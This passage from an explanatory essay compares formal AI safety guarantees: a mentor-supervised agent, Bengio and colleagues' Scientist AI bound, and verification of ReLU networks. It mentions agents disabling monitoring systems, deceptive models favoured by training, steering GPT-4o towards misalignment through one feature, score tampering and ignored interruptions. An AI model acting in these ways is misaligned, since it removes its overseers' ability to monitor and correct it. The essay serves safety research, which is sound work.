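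Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent asks for guidance less and less often and that it eventually does about as well as its best mentor, on average over time. They also prove that the optimising part of the agent will never make a simple, checkable event happen unless a mentor has already done so.

The theorem covers only harms that a short program can recognise and that no mentor has caused. If a mentor once disables a monitoring system for maintenance, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't disable it for another reason. The first difficulty in practice may therefore be finding mentors who never do anything dangerous, even for a good reason.

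### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another approach, called Scientist AI, which pairs a predictor with separate safety checks that determine how its answers are used. The predictor is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset, so it considers every plausible interpretation of an instruction. Suppose an action is harmless under an interpretation with 92% of the weight and deadly under one with 8%. A system that uses only the most likely interpretation would treat the action as safe, but a Bayesian system would estimate an 8% chance of death and could block it.

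In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a formal safety argument for this design. To stop the predictor from imitating people, they change how the training data represents text. If a web page calls a drug safe, the data records that the page's author wrote this, and the drug's actual safety is a hidden variable that the predictor has to estimate.

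The proofs also require *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing rewards or selects a predictor for what its answers cause. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on later outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their results after release. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, a separate program chooses between them using written criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm.

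Their main theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training loss. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the safety checks in place, raises the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share in any band. At every step of training,

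P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

This follows from averaging over the bands. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is a trillion, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem doesn't give either number, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate them directly in practice.

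R_shell is expected to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can severely harm the mental health of 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

It is doubtful that the errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative. Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o give misaligned answers on many subjects by strengthening a single internal feature. If one such feature made a predictor underestimate harm in general, all 10,000 errors could occur together. Training produces such features, so C_bad could be very large even if R_shell is tiny.

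The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training does not push the optimiser towards dangerous predictors. Byrnes made a similar argument about postdiction. Hubinger replied that training may favour a deceptive model because it is simple, and that reply applies here too. I therefore expect the assumption that C_bad is small to fail first.

Researchers could look for evidence against the bound by sampling many predictors at random from one band. If many were dangerous, that would show that R_shell is not small. If none of N samples were dangerous, that would show only that the dangerous share of the band is probably below 3/N. With a million samples, that limit is three in a million, far too high to establish a share of one in a trillion.

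### Whether more computation makes the predictor safer

Supporters of Scientist AI hope that more computation will bring the predictor closer to the posterior, making it more accurate and safer. Bengio and colleagues assume this convergence rather than prove it. They require a training objective that only the exact posterior can satisfy perfectly, but this doesn't show that the optimiser will reach the posterior. In experiments by Rocha and colleagues, trained networks missed the best possible fit even to a simple curve.

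The safety theorem doesn't supply the missing proof, because its bound is the same at every step of training and so doesn't get tighter with more computation.

Even reaching the exact posterior might not keep the risk within the limit. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that it would when combined with the safety checks, but many individually acceptable answers could still add up to an unacceptable risk. They also measure danger using the posterior's own estimates of harm. If the data gives no sign that a chemical is poisonous, the predictor will miss the hazard and won't count as dangerous under their definition. More data might correct this, but more computation can't.

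The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, groups of interacting predictors, or the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The last omission matters because companies that want an agent could combine the predictor with software that pursues goals.

### Proving facts about a finished network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a finished system, so unlike testing, it can cover infinitely many inputs. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can check exactly whether that function breaks a rule anywhere in the relevant range of inputs.

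For the braking car, an engineer could use a verifier to check whether the network's output falls more than 0.1 below x² for any x from 0 to 6. The verifier would find a violation, such as the prediction of 27 at x = 6, where the car needs 36. Verification can therefore help with distributional shift, but only if the engineer thinks to include the unfamiliar inputs, because a proof for speeds from 0 to 3 does not cover a speed of 6.

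The computation needed to verify a network can grow very quickly with the network's size. If a network has 300 hidden units that can each be on or off, there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, although a good verifier can rule out most of them in large groups. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each.

Faster methods calculate a range for each unit instead of checking every combination, but the ranges can be too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, so is ReLU(x), and a simple range calculation puts ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Such errors can accumulate from layer to layer. Range-based methods have proved claims about image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually narrow ones, such as that tiny changes to one picture won't change its label.

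Verifying an agent's policy also requires a model of the world it acts in. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe that world, there are about a million possible states, and a program can check them all. With 100 facts there are about 10^30, too many to check. The program used in Atari games avoided this problem by looking only five steps ahead, so it missed mistakes with delayed effects.

The first obstacle to proving a language model safe may be stating the rule it must satisfy. An engineer can write down a safe braking distance, but nobody has a formula that separates manipulative text from honest advice. Even with such a formula, current methods are far from proving that a model with billions of parameters satisfies it in every possible conversation.

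### The guarantees compared

The table also includes four guarantees from earlier sections.

| Guarantee | Source of safety | Main assumptions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most about 3/N failures per use after N clean tests, with 95% confidence | None of the three, since it concerns only the finished model's behaviour | Independent tests that match later use | Rare failures and distributional shift |
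| A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers | Objective | A secure scorer, and no influence over erasures | Readers still react to the answers |
| Competing predictors lead to the decision-maker's preferred action | Objective | All predictors know the true probabilities | Influence on how people carry out the action |
| Decoupled approval doesn't reinforce tampering | Optimiser | Tampering shifts all scores in a situation equally | Actions that raise only their own scores |
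| Q-learning can ignore interruptions | Optimiser | The robot records the action it actually took | It may also ignore real obstacles |
| A cautious imitator rarely causes what the demonstrator almost never would | Objective, plus a rule for acting under uncertainty | A correct model on the list, a small enough α and an available demonstrator | Too many questions and too many models to run |
| An agent close to the cautious imitator is also close to the demonstrator | Objective, plus the same rule | The same, and a way to compute the imitator | No practical version exists |
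| A "golden handcuffs" agent is never the first to cause a simple event | Inductive bias, plus a mentor who can take over | An ideal Bayesian agent and safe mentors | Complicated harms, and events that a mentor has already caused |
| Scientist AI training rarely produces a dangerous predictor | Objective and optimiser | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them much | Nobody can calculate the bound |
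| A verified network obeys a stated rule for every input in a range | The finished network, with an architecture that makes proof feasible | A correct rule, range and model of the world | Large models, and harms that no formula captures |
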